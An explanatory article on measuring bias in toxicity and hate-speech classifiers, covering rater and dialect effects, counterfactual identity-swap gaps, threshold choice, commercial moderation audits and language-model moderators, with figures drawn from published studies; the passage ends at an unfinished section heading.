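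The best-known evidence of such a prejudice is about dialect, so the groups here are tweets in different dialects rather than comments that mention different identities. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of labelled tweets, using a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. In one collection of about 25,000 tweets, that probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on those labels wrongly classified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

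Those rates alone can't show that the labels were biased. The classifier's overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), as might happen if the groups really had different base rates. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, and said that testing this assumption would take a deep understanding of social norms.

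In their second experiment, they asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each of three conditions. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also learned its likely dialect, and some were told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers who saw only the tweet said it could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. This fell to 33.1% when workers knew the dialect and 30.1% when they were told to consider race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both of these conditions.

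So part of what a classifier learns about a dialect depends on what its raters knew. The experiment doesn't show which ratings were right. About 75% of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues varied the raters instead of the instructions. They took 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, a third chosen because they mentioned African Americans and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people. Each comment received five ratings from each of three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group who were neither.

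On average, the pools hardly differed. The odds that a control rater called a comment toxic were 0.957 times those for an LGBTQ rater, and the difference between control and African American raters could have been due to chance. But the pools disagreed in both directions on individual comments. For about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's mean rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Four of the five control raters found a comment expressing fear for the writer's gay relatives toxic, but none of the five LGBTQ raters did. A comment calling homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour was rated toxic by all five LGBTQ raters and no control raters.

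These are extreme cases from a large sample, and with only five ratings from each pool, some large differences will be due to chance. The study had a single control pool, so it can't show how often two pools of the same kind would disagree this much. Identity does seem to matter, since 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments without large disagreements.

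Goyal and colleagues then trained a model on each pool's labels and measured AUC on three test sets.

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| *HateCheck* | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did best on the first two sets and worst on Civil Comments. This may be because ordinary crowd workers labeled Civil Comments, so a model that learned a different standard scores lower where its output differs from their labels. Results for individual groups also differed between models. Compared with the control model, the LGBTQ model had a better BPSN AUC for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and a slightly better one for "gay". The African American model improved on "muslim" but got worse on "gay" and "queer". Goyal and colleagues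 trained only one model per pool, so some of these differences might not appear in a second training run. Even so, pools that agreed closely on average produced models with different biases, so a small average difference between raters does not guarantee that the labels are safe.

### Telling a real difference from a labelling one

Researchers could measure how much of a difference in base rates comes from the labels by having several pools of raters label the same random samples of comments about a group and background comments. The identity-labelled part of Civil Comments isn't a random sample, so it wouldn't be suitable. One pool should consist of members of the group, another of raters who receive information about dialect and context, and two more of ordinary raters, to show how much ratings vary by chance. If the difference in base rates is about the same in every pool, it probably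 comes from the comments themselves. If it shrinks when the raters know more about the group, the original labels created part of it.

Even if all the pools of raters agreed completely, they could share a prejudice, and Goyal and colleagues point out that people can be biased against their own communities. Evidence that doesn't depend on raters would help. Criminologists face the same problem with arrest records. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that criminologists have compared the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crimes with victims' descriptions of offenders, and found that the two match. A site could check, separately for each group, how often people leave a discussion after comments that raters called toxic.

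Until someone does this, we can make a rough guess from the existing numbers. For the base rate of comments mentioning homosexuality to fall from 28.4% to the overall 8.0%, about 72% of the toxic labels on those comments would have to be wrong. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, telling raters about dialect or race reduced the average rating by a fifth. A reduction of that size would leave the base rate at about 23%. The comparison is loose because the experiment was about dialect on Twitter, and the instructions may have removed only some of the raters' bias. Still, it suggests that biased labels explain the smaller part of the difference, and that comments about homosexuality on those news sites really were toxic more often than comments overall.

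## The case for comparing the same sentence with the identity changed

Error rates, AUCs and calibration all compare comments about a group with comments about something else. A difference in these metrics can therefore come from what people wrote or how raters labelled it, as well as from the model. A developer can avoid this by scoring a sentence, replacing "gay" with "straight", and scoring it again. Only the identity word differs, so it must have caused any change in the score.

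In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) compared the scores that a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments gave to sentences differing only in the identity mentioned. It gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. On this view, the bias is the difference of 0.96, and a fair classifier would give both sentences nearly the same score.

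### The counterfactual token fairness gap

Garg and colleagues turned the idea into a measure, the counterfactual token fairness gap. ("Counterfactual" refers to the altered sentence, and a "token" is roughly a word.) Let *f*(*x*) be the score of a comment *x*, and let Φ(*x*) be the set of versions made by swapping its identity word for others on a list. Then

gap(*x*) = the average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| over all *x′* in Φ(*x*)

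If a sentence scores 0.60 with "gay", 0.20 with "straight" and 0.30 with "Muslim", the gap for the "gay" version is the average of its differences from the other two, 0.40 and 0.30, which is 0.35. The gap for a dataset is the average gap over all its comments that have such versions.

When only the identity in a sentence changes, each sentence serves as its own comparison, so base rates don't enter the calculation. The method doesn't need toxicity labels, and a developer can test a rarely mentioned group by inserting its name into as many sentences as necessary. Outsiders can use the method too, since it requires only the scores. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) used swaps to audit four commercial moderation services in *Watching the Watchers*. Bias seemed mostly gone for women but remained for LGBTQ+ people and people of colour.

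Taking absolute values hides the direction of the bias. Hartmann and colleagues keep the sign in their 2025 audit. In their example, "Being White is fun" averaged 0.33 across the services and "Being Asian is fun" averaged 0.21. This difference penalises the dominant group, which an absolute gap of 0.12 wouldn't show.

Small differences in score can change many decisions. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) took 4,000 real online comments and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. The highest and lowest toxicity scores for the same comment differed by 0.10 to 0.12 on average. The paper estimates that, depending on the threshold, a swap could change the label of 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic.

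### Training a model to ignore the swap

Garg and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the gap:

- Blindness replaces every identity word on a list with the same placeholder.
- Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments, with the same labels as the originals.
- Logit pairing adds a penalty during training whenever a comment and its swapped version get different logits. The logit of a score *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

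Training used 35 identity words, and 12 others were kept for testing. The table shows logit pairing at its strongest setting. The gaps for real comments were measured on short, harmless comments from another internet forum.

| | Baseline | Blindness | Augmentation | Logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the "gay" sentence | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Score of the "straight" sentence | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
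| Gap, real comments | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| Gap, real comments, other 12 words | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.076 |
| Gap, template sentences | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.004 |

Blindness reduces the gap to zero, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 would now wrongly remove both sentences. The fourth row shows that even logit pairing barely helped with words that weren't on the training list, so a developer who trains and tests on the same list will overestimate the improvement.

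Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every model. But at a threshold of 0.5, the models with smaller gaps flagged fewer harmless comments containing identity words and missed more toxic ones. The logit pairing model missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline caught, and caught 20 that the baseline missed. Since comments crossed the threshold in both directions, the model didn't lower all scores uniformly. It could still have shifted scores separately for each identity word, lowering them for comments containing "gay" and raising them for comments containing "straight". An AUC for the comments containing each word would help settle this, but Garg and colleagues don't give one.

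### Swaps that should change the score

A good classifier should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They judged that 27 of the 83 newly missed toxic comments had asymmetric counterfactuals. In those cases, the model missed the abuse at least partly because it had learned to ignore the word that made the comment abusive.

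They expected the problem to be rarer in harmless comments, so they concentrated on those when measuring the gap. This requires some of the labelling that swaps were supposed to avoid. They also applied the logit pairing penalty only to harmless comments, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The model had learned to represent all the identity words in nearly the same way, whether or not the comment was toxic.

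*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) tries to filter out bad swaps by keeping only those that GPT-2, an early language model, scores as at least as likely as the original sentence. For example, in a hateful sentence telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, "Hispanics" is a plausible replacement for "Mexicans", but "women" is not. On posts from the social network Gab, logit pairing with this filter cut the gap on template sentences by more than half and left accuracy at detecting hate unchanged (an F1 score of 73.3). Pairing all swaps of non-hateful posts, as Garg and colleagues had proposed, reduced F1 to 70.0 and hardly changed the template gap.

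When the researchers themselves chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence, their choice matched the GPT-2 filter's 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Someone who expects a score to match how often readers find a comment toxic has a different objection. If readers find an ambiguous comment toxic more often when it mentions gay people, giving both versions the same score makes at least one score wrong. So swapping the identity doesn't resolve the disagreement between calibration and equal error rates.

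### Why a smaller gap may mean nothing

A more basic problem is that the measure can improve even though the model has learned nothing. Multiplying every score by 0.625 shrinks every gap by 37.5%. This would cut Garg and colleagues' baseline gap from 0.140 to 0.088, a much larger reduction than augmentation achieved. Other ways of lowering scores can widen a gap. Squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.7 gives 0.81 and 0.49, so the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.32.

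Measuring the gap in logits, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues do, solves only part of the problem. Subtracting 1 from every logit lowers every score but leaves the logit gaps unchanged, while halving every logit halves the gaps. Neither change affects the order of the comments, so subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC stay the same.

A developer could make the gap independent of the scale by using ranks. If a sentence scores 0.60 with "gay" and 0.20 with "straight", the developer can compare both scores with those of the twenty background comments in the forty-comment example. With ties counted as half, the first version outscores 57.5% of them and the second 32.5%, so the gap is 25 percentage points. Multiplying all the scores by 0.625 would reduce the raw gap from 0.40 to 0.25 but leave the rank gap at 25 points.

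Using ranks doesn't protect against a shift in a whole group's scores, though. Subtracting 0.40 from the score of every comment that contains "gay" would close this gap, but the model would be no better at telling toxic comments about gay people from harmless ones. The swap gap measures how much the identity word affects the score, so a developer who wants to measure that ability also has to report subgroup AUC.

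### Dutch hate speech

A study of Dutch shows how hard a swap gap can be to interpret. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) started with 2,649 social media posts that contained at least one of 85 terms for social groups. They swapped the terms in four ways, two of which used large language models, and each method produced between 15,175 and 49,104 new posts. They then trained BERTje, a Dutch language model, further on each set.

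To measure the gap, they inserted the 85 terms into 17 harmless templates, such as "hug [group]", and 17 toxic ones, such as "destroy [group]". They also tested the models on real posts.

| | Before | After, range of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Swap gap, harmless templates | 0.36 | 0.001–0.011 |
| Swap gap, toxic templates | 0.11 | 0.20–0.32 |
| Share of "offensive" posts caught | 91% | 80–81% |
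| Share of "offensive" verdicts that were right | 63% | 76–79% |
| Accuracy on all real posts | 75% | 77–79% |

After training, the gap almost disappeared on harmless sentences but roughly doubled or tripled on toxic ones, so whether a model flagged a call to destroy a group depended more on which group was named. Terms for skin colour were an exception, as their gap on toxic sentences shrank in all four models.

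Bauer and colleagues call the result for toxic sentences counterintuitive and suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise. But lower scores alone could produce the same pattern, because Bauer and colleagues calculated the gap from the model's verdicts (toxic or not) rather than from its scores. Suppose a harmless sentence scores between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the group it names, and a toxic one scores between 0.70 and 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, swaps can change the verdict only on the harmless sentence. Multiplying every score by 0.625 lowers the ranges to 0.28 to 0.44 and 0.44 to 0.59, so swaps can then change the verdict only on the toxic sentence.

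The results on real posts also fit a more lenient model, which catches fewer offensive posts but is right more often when it calls a post offensive. The small gain in accuracy may mean that the model separates offensive from inoffensive posts better, or that the original model was too strict. A shift towards leniency is the simpler explanation, but better separation remains possible because the study gives no AUC.

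### Do swaps and error gaps agree?

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) studied whether estimates of how much each word contributed to a prediction can help find or reduce bias. It measured both group and individual fairness on the same models. Its individual measure, which is close to the swap gap, is the average change in the predicted class's score when a comment's identity words are changed to refer to another group. Its group measures compare error rates between, for example, comments that mention Black people and comments that mention white people.

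The table gives results for the language model BERT on Civil Comments before and after training with swapped comments. All figures are in percentage points, so a score change of 0.01 appears as 1.

| | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score change after a swap | 3.17 → 0.50 | 0.66 → 0.50 | 1.27 → 0.90 |
| FPR disparity | 0.50 → 5.88 | 0.03 → 2.00 | 5.77 → 5.67 |
| FNR disparity | 10.04 → 18.45 | 11.98 → 7.57 | 30.90 → 24.12 |

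The measures agree for religion, disagree completely for race and partly agree for gender. Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on three more models. In all four, training on identity swaps made scores less sensitive to race words, but both racial error gaps grew. Across the four models and three kinds of identity, the swap measure improved every time, but 13 of the 24 error gaps got worse.

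Some of this disagreement may be noise in the error gaps. When Wang and colleagues ranked models by swap sensitivity on a few hundred comments, the ranking predicted the test-set ranking well. Rankings by error gaps predicted the test results no better than chance. Swaps have this advantage because comparing two versions of one comment removes most of the variation between comments. Noise is a less convincing explanation for race, where the gaps grew in all four models, although the models were tested on the same comments.

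The two kinds of measure can disagree about which group a model is biased against. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, found that BERT caught 2.8 percentage points fewer of the toxic comments about women than of those about men. But when they changed the gender in the same toxic comments, it caught 2.3 points more of the female versions than of the male ones. Training on gender-swapped comments reduced the gap between versions to 0.4 points but left the gap between comments about women and comments about men at 2.6. Duplicating comments to balance the training data reversed the gap between comments about women and men, and more than doubled the gap between versions.

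Both results can be right, because people don't write the same things about women and men. Chen and colleagues showed this with a simpler model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. When they set the weight of every gendered word to zero, swaps had no effect, but for most occupations the model still recognised people of one gender more often than the other. It was using other words that go with gender, which a swap test doesn't change.

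### Template sentences and real comments

Templates make it easy to swap identities, and it is usually obvious whether they are toxic. But templates are short, so the identity word makes up much of the text the classifier scores, and the results can depend on the wording. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took five of Jigsaw's templates and wrote 43 variations with similar meanings, for example changing "is a" to "can be described as a". They computed Dixon and colleagues' equality differences for the same model on the original templates and on the variations. The false positive equality difference fell from 7.69 to 5.78, while the false negative equality difference rose from 1.22 to 2.77.

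For one of the templates, false positives varied more between groups than false negatives did in the original wording, but false negatives varied more in the new wordings. A single template also supplied about 95% of the test sentences, so they were less varied than their number suggested. The same may be true of the 77,000 sentences in the Wikipedia experiment.

Whether a remedy appears to work can also depend on whether it is tested on templates or real comments. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, augmentation reduced the gap slightly on harmless real comments (from 0.140 to 0.127) but increased it on harmless templates (from 0.180 to 0.226).

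Real comments are harder to swap correctly. Garg and colleagues used only comments of up to ten tokens because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense. A sentence like "Christians go to church" needs two changes to become a sensible sentence about Jews. In the Dutch study, one method turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". The Dutch idiom "to make someone black" means to discredit them, but a language model treated it as a reference to skin colour and changed it to "make someone white". Another replaced a football club's colours, red, black and green, with "student, teacher and principal". A large score change after a swap like that is not evidence of bias, so someone has to read at least a sample of the swapped comments before trusting the average.

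## How far the choice of threshold changes the verdict

In the forty-comment example, the choice of threshold alone can make the classifier look badly biased or not biased at all.

| Threshold | FPR, group | FPR, background | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 80% | 20 points | 0 points |
| 0.3 | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 0 points |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0% | 70 points | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 50 points | 0 points |
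| 0.7 | 20% | 0% | 20 points | −10 points |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0 points | −10 points |

Any gap between the two groups' FPRs must change in size as the threshold moves. At a threshold of 0 the software flags every comment, so both FPRs are 100%, and above the highest score it flags nothing, so both are 0%. Because the gap is zero at both extremes for every classifier, showing that it vanishes at a high enough threshold is not evidence about whether a particular model is biased.

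With some classifiers, the gap also changes sign as the threshold moves. In the example it keeps its sign, because the group's FPR is never below the background's. If each FPR is plotted against the threshold, the gap changes sign where the two curves cross. Suppose again that every harmless background comment scores 0.20, while half of the group's harmless comments score 0.10 and half score 0.60. At a threshold of 0.15, the software flags all of the harmless background comments and half of the group's, so the gap is −50 points. At 0.5, it flags none of the harmless background comments and half of the group's, so the gap is +50 points. Two sites using this model at these two thresholds could reach opposite conclusions about whom it treats worse. Curves cross most easily when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's.

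The average score shows what the gap does on the whole. A comment that scores 0.6 gets flagged at 60% of all thresholds between 0 and 1, so a set's mean score equals its flag rate averaged over those thresholds. It follows that

average FPR gap = mean score of the group's harmless comments − mean score of the background's harmless comments

In the forty-comment example, this is 0.49 − 0.17, or 32 points. If the two means are equal, the positive and negative parts of the gap cancel out, so either the gap is zero at every threshold or it changes sign.

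### Few comments at the extremes

The ends of the curves are also the least reliable parts. The Civil Comments data contains about 1,970 harmless comments that mention transgender people. If a classifier flags 10% of them at a threshold of 0.5, that is 197 comments, and the estimated rate has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. If it flags 0.5% at a threshold of 0.9, that is only ten comments, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.9%. If the background rate is 0.4%, the classifier could be flagging these comments less often than others or more than twice as often.

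Measuring bias as a ratio of error rates makes the verdict depend even more on the threshold. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah warn in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) that dividing one error rate by another can exaggerate a bias when both rates are low, and they recommend using differences unless the original rates are also reported. The same problem affects ratios of false negative rates at very low thresholds, where the classifier misses very few toxic comments.

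Commercial audits also have this problem at ordinary thresholds. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues included 202 ToxiGen statements about women, half of them harmless. Perspective flagged 1.2% of all harmless ToxiGen statements, so an auditor should expect about one false positive among those about women. TensorFlow's guide to its fairness tool advises developers to use confidence intervals for this reason.

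Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the decision on only a few comments, so estimates at neighbouring thresholds share nearly all of their data and most of their errors. A curve that stays above another at a hundred thresholds therefore does not provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

### The toxic-bert dialect test

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition, across the full range of thresholds. The test used 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. At every threshold except the extremes, the model flagged a larger share of the tweets in African American English. Their mean toxicity score was 0.279, compared with 0.148 for the tweets in Standard American English, so the gap in flag rates averages 13 percentage points over all thresholds.

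The gap in flag rates clearly seems to keep its sign as the threshold changes, but Ghimire calls these rates false positive rates, which is correct only if all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The tweets had no toxicity labels, and Ghimire assumed that they were harmless while acknowledging that some may not have been. The dialect labels came from another model, and Ghimire kept tweets that it assigned to a dialect with a probability above 80%.

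We can calculate how much more common toxic tweets would have to be in African American English to explain the difference of 0.131 in mean scores. Suppose toxic-bert treats the dialects identically, so that harmless tweets have the same mean score in both, and so do toxic ones. Because the means for toxic and harmless tweets can't differ by more than 1, the share of toxic tweets would have to be at least 13 percentage points higher in African American English. If toxic tweets scored only 0.7 higher than harmless ones on average, the share would have to be 19 points higher. A difference that large seems unlikely for ordinary tweets, and it would be surprising given what Sap and colleagues found about raters and dialect. Still, human labels for a few hundred of the tweets would be better evidence than this calculation.

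Ghimire also writes that the model penalises one group for saying exactly the same thing in a different dialect. The sweep can't show that, because the two sets contain different tweets. The model's mean obscenity score was also much higher for African American English (0.186 against 0.077), so swearing may explain part of the gap.

Two sentences from Ghimire's demonstration tool differ only in the religion they name. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scores 0.6806, and the same sentence with "Muslim" scores 0.8995. A site would flag only the second at a threshold of 0.7, both at 0.5 and neither at 0.9. Swapping the word changes the decision at 22% of all thresholds, which is the difference between the two scores. The swap gap of Garg and colleagues can be read the same way, as the share of thresholds at which changing the identity would change the decision.

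### When the sign stays the same

Even with perfect labels and calibrated scores, a difference in base rates can produce a gap between groups that keeps its sign at every threshold, so such a gap doesn't prove that the model is biased. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the group with the higher base rate had the higher FPR and the lower FNR at every shared threshold. Raising all of a group's scores would produce the same pattern. A threshold sweep can therefore show that a conclusion doesn't depend on the threshold, but an auditor needs a calibration check to tell which explanation is right.

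The two error gaps can also move in opposite directions. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports a threshold sweep in which the difference in FPR between groups approached zero as the threshold rose, while the difference in FNR approached one. An auditor who tested that system at a high threshold and reported only false positives would have called it nearly fair.

A change of sign is easy to construct, but documented cases in toxicity classifiers are hard to find. This may be because an identity word usually shifts scores in one direction, or because auditors often test only one threshold. The evidence makes the first two patterns look normal, but it is too limited to show that the third is rare.

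Changing the threshold can affect the comparison between two models less than it affects the gap between groups in each model. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) compared a model trained for fairness with an ordinary one at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, using data on income, credit and reoffending. On the income data, the fair model was never worse on the paper's measure of unfairness. On the reoffending data, it was better at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9, and on the credit data there was little difference. But the researchers retrained the fair model for each threshold. A site that buys a model and later raises the threshold without retraining it could get less stable results.

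### Commercial services at one threshold

Well-known audits of commercial services mostly report results at a single threshold. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested services from OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai at a threshold of 0.5. They compared the share of comments that each service flagged in different groups, and found the largest differences for sexual orientation. Google's service seemed the fairest, close in fairness to a program that flags comments at random.

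They also found that Google's service flagged a larger share of comments than the other three did. In the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's service wrongly flagged 58% of harmless texts from Civil Comments. When software flags most comments in every group, the groups' flag rates cannot differ much. A higher threshold could therefore reveal a difference that does not appear at 0.5. Achara and Chhabra repeated their test at 0.7 and report that the change can improve or worsen fairness, so their ranking of the services may hold only at the threshold they chose.

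Hartmann and colleagues didn't sweep thresholds either, but they reported AUC alongside the error rates, which gives some idea of what a sweep would show. On Civil Comments, Amazon's service and Perspective have nearly the same AUC, 0.974 and 0.972. Amazon's service flags 7.5% of harmless texts and misses 8.1% of toxic ones, while Perspective flags 3.3% and misses 20.9%. Amazon's accuracy is more than four percentage points higher, but much of that difference probably comes from where the threshold falls on each service's scale. A site could very likely get close to Amazon's results by lowering Perspective's threshold.

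For some groups, no threshold would help much. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only half of them were hateful. The pinned AUC for this group was 0.49, about what random scores would give. Borkan and colleagues found faults in pinned AUC, but this result still suggests that a higher threshold would have let through hateful and harmless statements alike.

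The researchers also made a less visible choice that works like a threshold. Each service returns scores for several categories, such as insults or threats, and the researchers used the highest score among the categories that matched each dataset. The software therefore flags a text if any of these categories reaches the threshold, so adding a category can raise the number of flagged texts but never lower it. Services with many relevant categories may look stricter than they would if the researchers had used one score from each.

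A small change in the threshold can have a large effect when many texts share the same score. *Toxic Bias* reports that Perspective gave German tweets certain exact scores repeatedly, with a handful of values accounting for more than 10% of all the scores. If one of those values sits at a site's threshold, raising the threshold slightly could release thousands of tweets. The same study found a median score of 0.132 for German tweets about vaccines and 0.012 for their English translations. Both medians are far below the usual thresholds of 0.5 to 0.7, so they are little help in judging which tweets a moderator would remove. The number of tweets above the threshold is a better guide, and it was about four times as high in German.

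### Choosing which error to count

Auditors who use the same threshold can still reach different findings if they count different errors. Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and compared the measures in use. In one of their sentiment models, which classified sentences as positive or negative, differences in false negative rate showed a marked bias on sentences about cisgender people, but differences in false positive rate showed none. The model had trouble only with the positive sentences about that group, so an auditor who looked only at negative sentences would have missed the bias.

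Of the 16 measures of group fairness that Czarnowska and colleagues list, 13 use a model's final predictions and so depend on a threshold or some equivalent rule. All the listed measures that compare altered versions of a sentence use probabilities instead. Swap tests and error gaps may disagree so often partly because they compare different outputs as well as different sentences. Czarnowska and colleagues advise using at least one measure of each type, because probabilities reveal differences too small to change a decision, and decisions show which differences have consequences.

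Research on debiasing has a similar problem. In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, and retrained hate speech classifiers on them. In a set of embeddings called Skipgrams, one method weakened the link between gendered and neutral words but strengthened stereotyped analogies. The classifier built on Skipgrams had originally missed less hate aimed at women than at men. After either of the two debiasing methods, it missed significantly more of the hate aimed at women. Most of the other effects on target groups were too uncertain to interpret.

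A developer who read only the first measure would have reported success. The error rates are also hard to interpret, because retraining can make a classifier more lenient overall. Repeating the comparison at thresholds that flag the same share of posts before and after retraining would show how much of the change was due to leniency.

### Thresholds in practice

TensorFlow's guide recommends starting from how people will encounter the model. If a camera app fails to detect someone's face, that person can't use it, so its developers should watch the false negative rate. For a toxicity filter, the guide recommends checking both the false positive and false negative rates, along with a measure such as accuracy or AUC, and repeating the evaluation at several thresholds. It also warns that equal results across groups on its measures don't make a system fair.

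This is sensible advice, but vendors of moderation services give customers little help in following it. In their 2025 audit of five services, Hartmann and colleagues found that only Perspective offered guidance on choosing a threshold. OpenAI told customers to choose carefully without explaining how, and Google left the choice and the testing to its customers.

Many research papers that use Perspective rely on ad hoc or unreported thresholds, and Hartmann and colleagues note that even the validated thresholds were tested only on particular tasks and datasets. A value such as 0.7 also looks more meaningful than it is, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic.

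Suppose, generously, that a score was an accurate probability on that dataset. To apply it to comments with a base rate *p*, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

true odds = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, a comment that scores 0.7 has a 17% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has a 44% chance. The chance reaches 50% at a score of 0.92. So if a researcher counts every comment above 0.7 as toxic, most of those just above the threshold may be harmless. This calculation optimistically assumes that the toxic comments in the two datasets are similar, and that the harmless ones are too.

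If a score measures the wrong thing, no choice of threshold will make it classify well. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison of Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets from members of Congress. Even at the best threshold, Perspective's F1 score was only 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of uncivil tweets caught, and its maximum is 1.) Because the comparison covered the full range of thresholds, a badly chosen threshold cannot explain the poor result.

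The range of thresholds that a bias audit should cover depends on who will use the result. A site with a fixed threshold needs the error gaps at that threshold and slightly above and below it, in case the developer updates the model. A vendor needs them across the range that its customers use. Evenly spaced thresholds often cover that range poorly, because most comments score close to zero. In Ghimire's test, the median score was about 0.05 even for tweets in African American English, so at least half of those tweets score below the lowest threshold in a sweep from 0.1 to 0.9. Thresholds that flag the top 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of all comments make better use of the data, and an auditor can use the same percentages for a different model.

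### Language models that return only a verdict

Many sites now use a language model to check whether a comment breaks their rules. The output may be a single word, such as "toxic" or "safe", with no score or visible threshold, but a threshold usually still exists.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.27 and "safe" 0.63, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. An auditor who can see these numbers can turn them into a score:

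score = Pr("unsafe") / (Pr("unsafe") + Pr("safe")) = 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.30

If the software always picks the more likely of the two words, it applies a threshold of 0.5 to this score. An operator can choose another threshold without changing the model or the prompt. When a service hides the probabilities but picks its words at random in proportion to them, an auditor can ask the same question many times and estimate the score from the share of "unsafe" answers. With twenty repetitions, that estimate moves in steps of 5 percentage points.

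The probability that a language model writes the word "unsafe" isn't the same as the probability that the comment is toxic. The score can change if the prompt asks for "yes" and "no" instead of "unsafe" and "safe". Training that rewards definite answers can also push the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 will then change very few decisions, and the error gap will look stable only because hardly any comments have scores in that range. Poor calibration of this kind doesn't necessarily change how the comments are ranked, so AUC may still be informative.

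The other option is to ask a language model for a number, as Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *When to Invoke*. They ask for the probability, to two decimal places, that a sentence is implicit hate speech. The model generates this number as text, so it may not match how often sentences given that number are hateful. If a model nearly always outputs 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, an auditor also has only a few thresholds to test.

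Their own illustration shows how easily a prompt can move such scores. The model gives one hostile sentence a score of 0.88 when it is about Black people, 0.69 when it is about white people and 0.82 when it is about immigrants. A second prompt includes instructions to judge the meaning, ignore the identity and keep the scores within 0.02 of each other. The scores become 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73, which nearly removes the swap gap, but the prompt explicitly required this.

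The effect of the new scores on a site depends on its threshold. At 0.7, the site would flag two of the three versions under the original scores and all three under the new ones. At 0.8, it would flag the attacks on Black people and immigrants under the original scores, but none of the three versions under the new ones.

Changing a written policy can have much the same effect as moving a threshold, but less openly. If a site changes its instruction from "flag attacks on a group" to "flag anything that might make a member of a group uncomfortable", the model will flag more comments, as it would with a lower threshold. A policy can also act as a group shift, for instance if it includes an instruction to take special care with one religion. Guard models, which are language models built to check text against rules, often take the policy as part of the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues point out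 that this leaves the definition of toxicity to whoever writes the prompt, and that people track prompt versions no better than they tracked model versions.

Replacing one language model with another can matter as much as rewriting the policy. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), several studies have found that language models often disagree markedly about the same content. Some of that disagreement may arise only because some models are stricter than others. If one model flags 30% of comments and another flags 10%, they must disagree on at least 20% of comments, even if they would rank every comment identically. Any disagreement beyond that minimum shows that they rank some comments differently or that their answers vary at random.

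### What verdicts alone can show

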